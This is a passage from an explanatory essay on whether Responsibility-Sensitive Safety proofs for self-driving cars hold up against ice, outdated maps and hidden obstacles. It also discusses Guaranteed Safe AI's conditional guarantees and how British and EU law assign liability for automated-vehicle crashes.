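Manheim answered that the RSS paper deals with most of these objections, including obstructions. He was right that it has rules for places without lanes, though those rules also assume the car has enough grip. He left slippery roads to "traditional engineering analysis and failure rates", the approach his post had already suggested for sensors and mechanical faults.

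Habryka then pointed out that the post said RSS cars would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. Nobody can prove that, he noted, because any car can be hit by someone else. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who illegally jump out and for acts of God such as meteors. Both men said they had not worked through the RSS proof in detail.

### Did changing "have" to "cause" fix the claim?

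The new wording is much closer to what RSS guarantees, but it still gives incorrect sensors as the only fault in the car that could lead it to cause an accident. That is wrong under RSS's own definition of responsibility. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a road user is responsible for an accident if it did not comply with the proper response.

In the earlier example, a car hits a broken-down lorry at 83 km/h because it had not detected the clear ice ahead. Its sensors measured the lorry's position correctly, and the controller ordered full braking when RSS required it, but the car slowed at only 0.1g. The proper response sets a minimum for the car's actual deceleration, in this case 0.8g, so ordering the brakes to achieve it is not enough. The lorry did nothing wrong by standing still, so the automated car is responsible under RSS.

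A misread layout can lead to the same verdict. If the council moves a stop sign and a car with an outdated map fails to give way there, the car hasn't made the response that the real priorities require.

In the obstruction case, responsibility depends on which vehicle fails to brake as it should. If the car has enough clear road when it pulls out around a parked truck and brakes when it should, but the oncoming driver never brakes, that driver is responsible. If the car pulls out and then can't brake at the assumed rate, the car is responsible, perhaps along with the other driver.

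Much of the disagreement arises because "RSS car" has two meanings. If it means a car that always makes the proper response, then it never causes an accident, and there is no need to mention sensors, because a car that fails to brake due to a bad sensor isn't an RSS car at that moment. The term can also mean a car that runs RSS software, which might cause an accident for several reasons, including bad sensors and ice. Passengers and regulators need to know about this second kind of car, because it is the kind a company can build and sell.

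Habryka also suspected that RSS would allow very reckless driving near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. That is too strong for residential streets, where RSS gives pedestrians priority and cars must be able to stop short of them. But a car with a green light at a crossing is allowed to drive at normal speed and assume that a waiting pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the pedestrian gets hit, but the car is not responsible under RSS. Manheim thinks fault is clear in such cases, which may be true.

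### Should the car have assumed less grip?

The best defence of RSS is that somebody set the car's assumed braking rate too high for ice. RSS allows a lower rate on ice. A car that assumes 0.1g starts responding 370 m from the lorry instead of 57.5 m. It then brakes at that rate or harder and stops in time, so the theorem holds.

This is a good defence of the theorem but not of the car, which failed to make the proper response under either braking assumption. It braked too weakly under the 0.8g assumption and started braking too late under the 0.1g assumption.

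To choose the right number, the car needs information about the ice while it is still on dry asphalt. So the defence still depends on solving the problem of estimating friction ahead of the car.

Manheim's answer, that engineers should treat this as a failure rate, is reasonable in principle, since they already do so for brakes and sensors. But the rate at which a car overestimates its grip is much harder to measure, as the previous section explained. Until somebody measures it, the engineering analysis will have a gap where Habryka's first objection applies.

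RSS is also stricter about the car's own grip than about other people's behaviour. The car can assume that nobody will brake harder than a set limit and that no hidden vehicle is going unreasonably fast, and it may be excused if either assumption proves false. The paper has no similar excuse for a car that reasonably believed the road was dry. Adding one would help manufacturers, but then a car could slide into a stationary vehicle and nobody would be responsible.

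### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, raised a more general objection under Manheim's post. He thought Manheim was following the standard methods of safety engineering, which work well for known hazards. Perception is harder because the system must also estimate its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this problem solved for the kind of variation the system was trained on, but not for things it has never encountered.

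To detect something new, the software needs an internal representation that distinguishes new things from familiar ones. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee such a representation. The software might mistake a new kind of personal vehicle for an ordinary pedestrian, and the vehicle could then move in a way no pedestrian can. He says toddlers, deer and kangaroos are also hard to predict. He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect measure of the gaps in the system's knowledge.

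Manheim accepted this as a general claim but denied that it affects the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. He compared it to software security, where programmers can prove that code is free of certain flaws even though a criminal may trick an employee into revealing a password. The comparison works when another driver causes the crash by running a red light, but less well when the car hits an unfamiliar object it failed to recognise, because that may well be the car's fault.

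Ice is a different kind of problem from the one Dietterich describes. Engineers know about ice and can include it in the model, but the car can't always detect where the road is icy. Even a complete list of hazards would therefore not solve the friction problem.

Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is mathematicians' jargon for "apart from". Researchers could then measure progress by how far they reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added "modulo assumptions" to his title. Dietterich also recommended the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that an organisation has to keep maintaining safety after a system is in use. As he summarises her work, the biggest threat is often budget cuts or the loss of the staff who maintain safety.

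The approach that Manheim was defending, Guaranteed Safe AI, already states its guarantees in this conditional form. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in that world model.

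For RSS, the world model contains the lanes and the limits on acceleration and braking, the specification is that the car is never responsible for a collision, and the verifier is the induction proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would add more to a car's world model, including the weather and the behaviour of other road users, often as probabilities. They also want runtime monitors to check the model's assumptions, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules for when those assumptions fail.

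They give a simple formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε (epsilon) in each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5 percent chance of a safe hour. Guaranteeing less than one failure in a billion hours would require an ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. As in the risk budget, most errors are probably harmless, but the value of ε can't be derived from the proof.

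Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can test a written assumption about braking, although the assumption may still be wrong.

Better proof tools won't remove this difficulty. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a British research programme that uses AI to produce proofs much faster and for much larger systems. Ammann writes that as this work scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

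### Crashes with no clear culprit

Another commenter on Manheim's post asked who causes a crash when a car slides on oil. If a saboteur poured the oil, the saboteur is at fault, but it might have leaked from a truck that tipped over by accident. If the road was icy instead, perhaps the city should have salted it earlier.

RSS can't divide the blame like this. It assigns blame only to road users in the dangerous situation who failed to respond properly. The truck may have left an hour ago and the city isn't a road user, so RSS can't blame either of them. If an automated car slides on the oil and can't brake at its assumed rate, the car is responsible under RSS. This result doesn't fit the commenter's suspicion that the model's developers wanted to prove that accidents were somebody else's fault.

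A hidden stopped car creates the opposite problem, in which nobody in the collision is clearly responsible. Suppose an automated car follows another at 25 m/s with the 22.1 m gap from the dry-road example. The leading car, 5 m long, swerves 10 m before reaching a stationary vehicle. The automated car now has about 37 m of clear road but needs 57.5 m to stop. If it has no room to swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 64 km/h, even if it carries out the proper response perfectly.

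Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that such an accident may have "no clear responsibility". RSS allowed the automated car to rely on the leader, which responded improperly but wasn't in the collision, so they are unsure whether to blame the leader. They prove that no collisions would happen if everybody followed the rules, including the rules for hidden objects. Somebody must therefore have broken a rule, but it may have been someone who wasn't in the crash.

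### How law and regulators assign responsibility

British law on compensation also uses the word "caused", but in a broader sense. Since April 2021, Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has made the insurer liable for injury or damage if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to show that the car broke a driving rule. The rule on liability also covers accidents that the car only partly caused.

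The table compares RSS with the likely result under this Act. Courts would still have to decide what caused each accident.

| Crash | Responsible under RSS | Likely result under the British Act |
|---|---|---|
| The car slides on undetected ice into a stopped lorry | The automated car | Its insurer pays |
| The car fails to give way because its map is out of date | The automated car | Its insurer pays |
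| The car slides on oil from a truck | The automated car | Its insurer pays and may claim from whoever is liable for the spill |
| The car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle | Unclear | The insurer pays if the automated car partly caused the crash, and may claim from the driver who swerved |
| A pedestrian steps out against a red light, too close for the car to stop | The pedestrian | The insurer pays little or nothing, depending on how far each caused the accident |

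The insurer can recover money from anyone else who is liable under common law or product liability law, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). The injured person can therefore be paid before the insurer and the manufacturer settle whether the tyres, the friction estimate or the map was at fault.

The European Union is making it easier to hold software developers liable. Its new rules apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to software and AI systems as well as physical goods. Product Law Perspective (2026) reports that the rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A substantial update after that date can bring an older product under the rules, which matters for cars whose driving software changes every few months.

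Regulators instead decide whether a car should be on the road at all. In June 2026 the British government published ten draft safety principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposes holding self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which it considers higher than the average driver's. It calls zero collisions unrealistic, and it has not set a numerical target because it doesn't expect enough data in the short to medium term.

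Several of the principles cover the failures that Habryka listed. Cars should adapt to road and weather conditions, keep safe margins, obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and stay within the limits of their design. The organisation that must keep the car safe and legal to drive itself is responsible for meeting the principles. American regulators likewise treated Waymo as the responsible company in the recalls described earlier, without needing to settle whether a proof had failed.

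On an icy road, the "careful and competent" standard could lead to a different verdict from RSS. If the temperature is near freezing and the road crosses a bridge, a careful driver slows down, so a car that keeps its speed fails the standard even if its camera classified the road as dry. If the ice comes from a burst pipe on a mild evening, a careful driver might have crashed too. Under RSS, the car would be responsible in both cases, while a regulator could reasonably excuse the second. Britain has yet to apply the standard because the full system for authorising self-driving cars isn't due until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.
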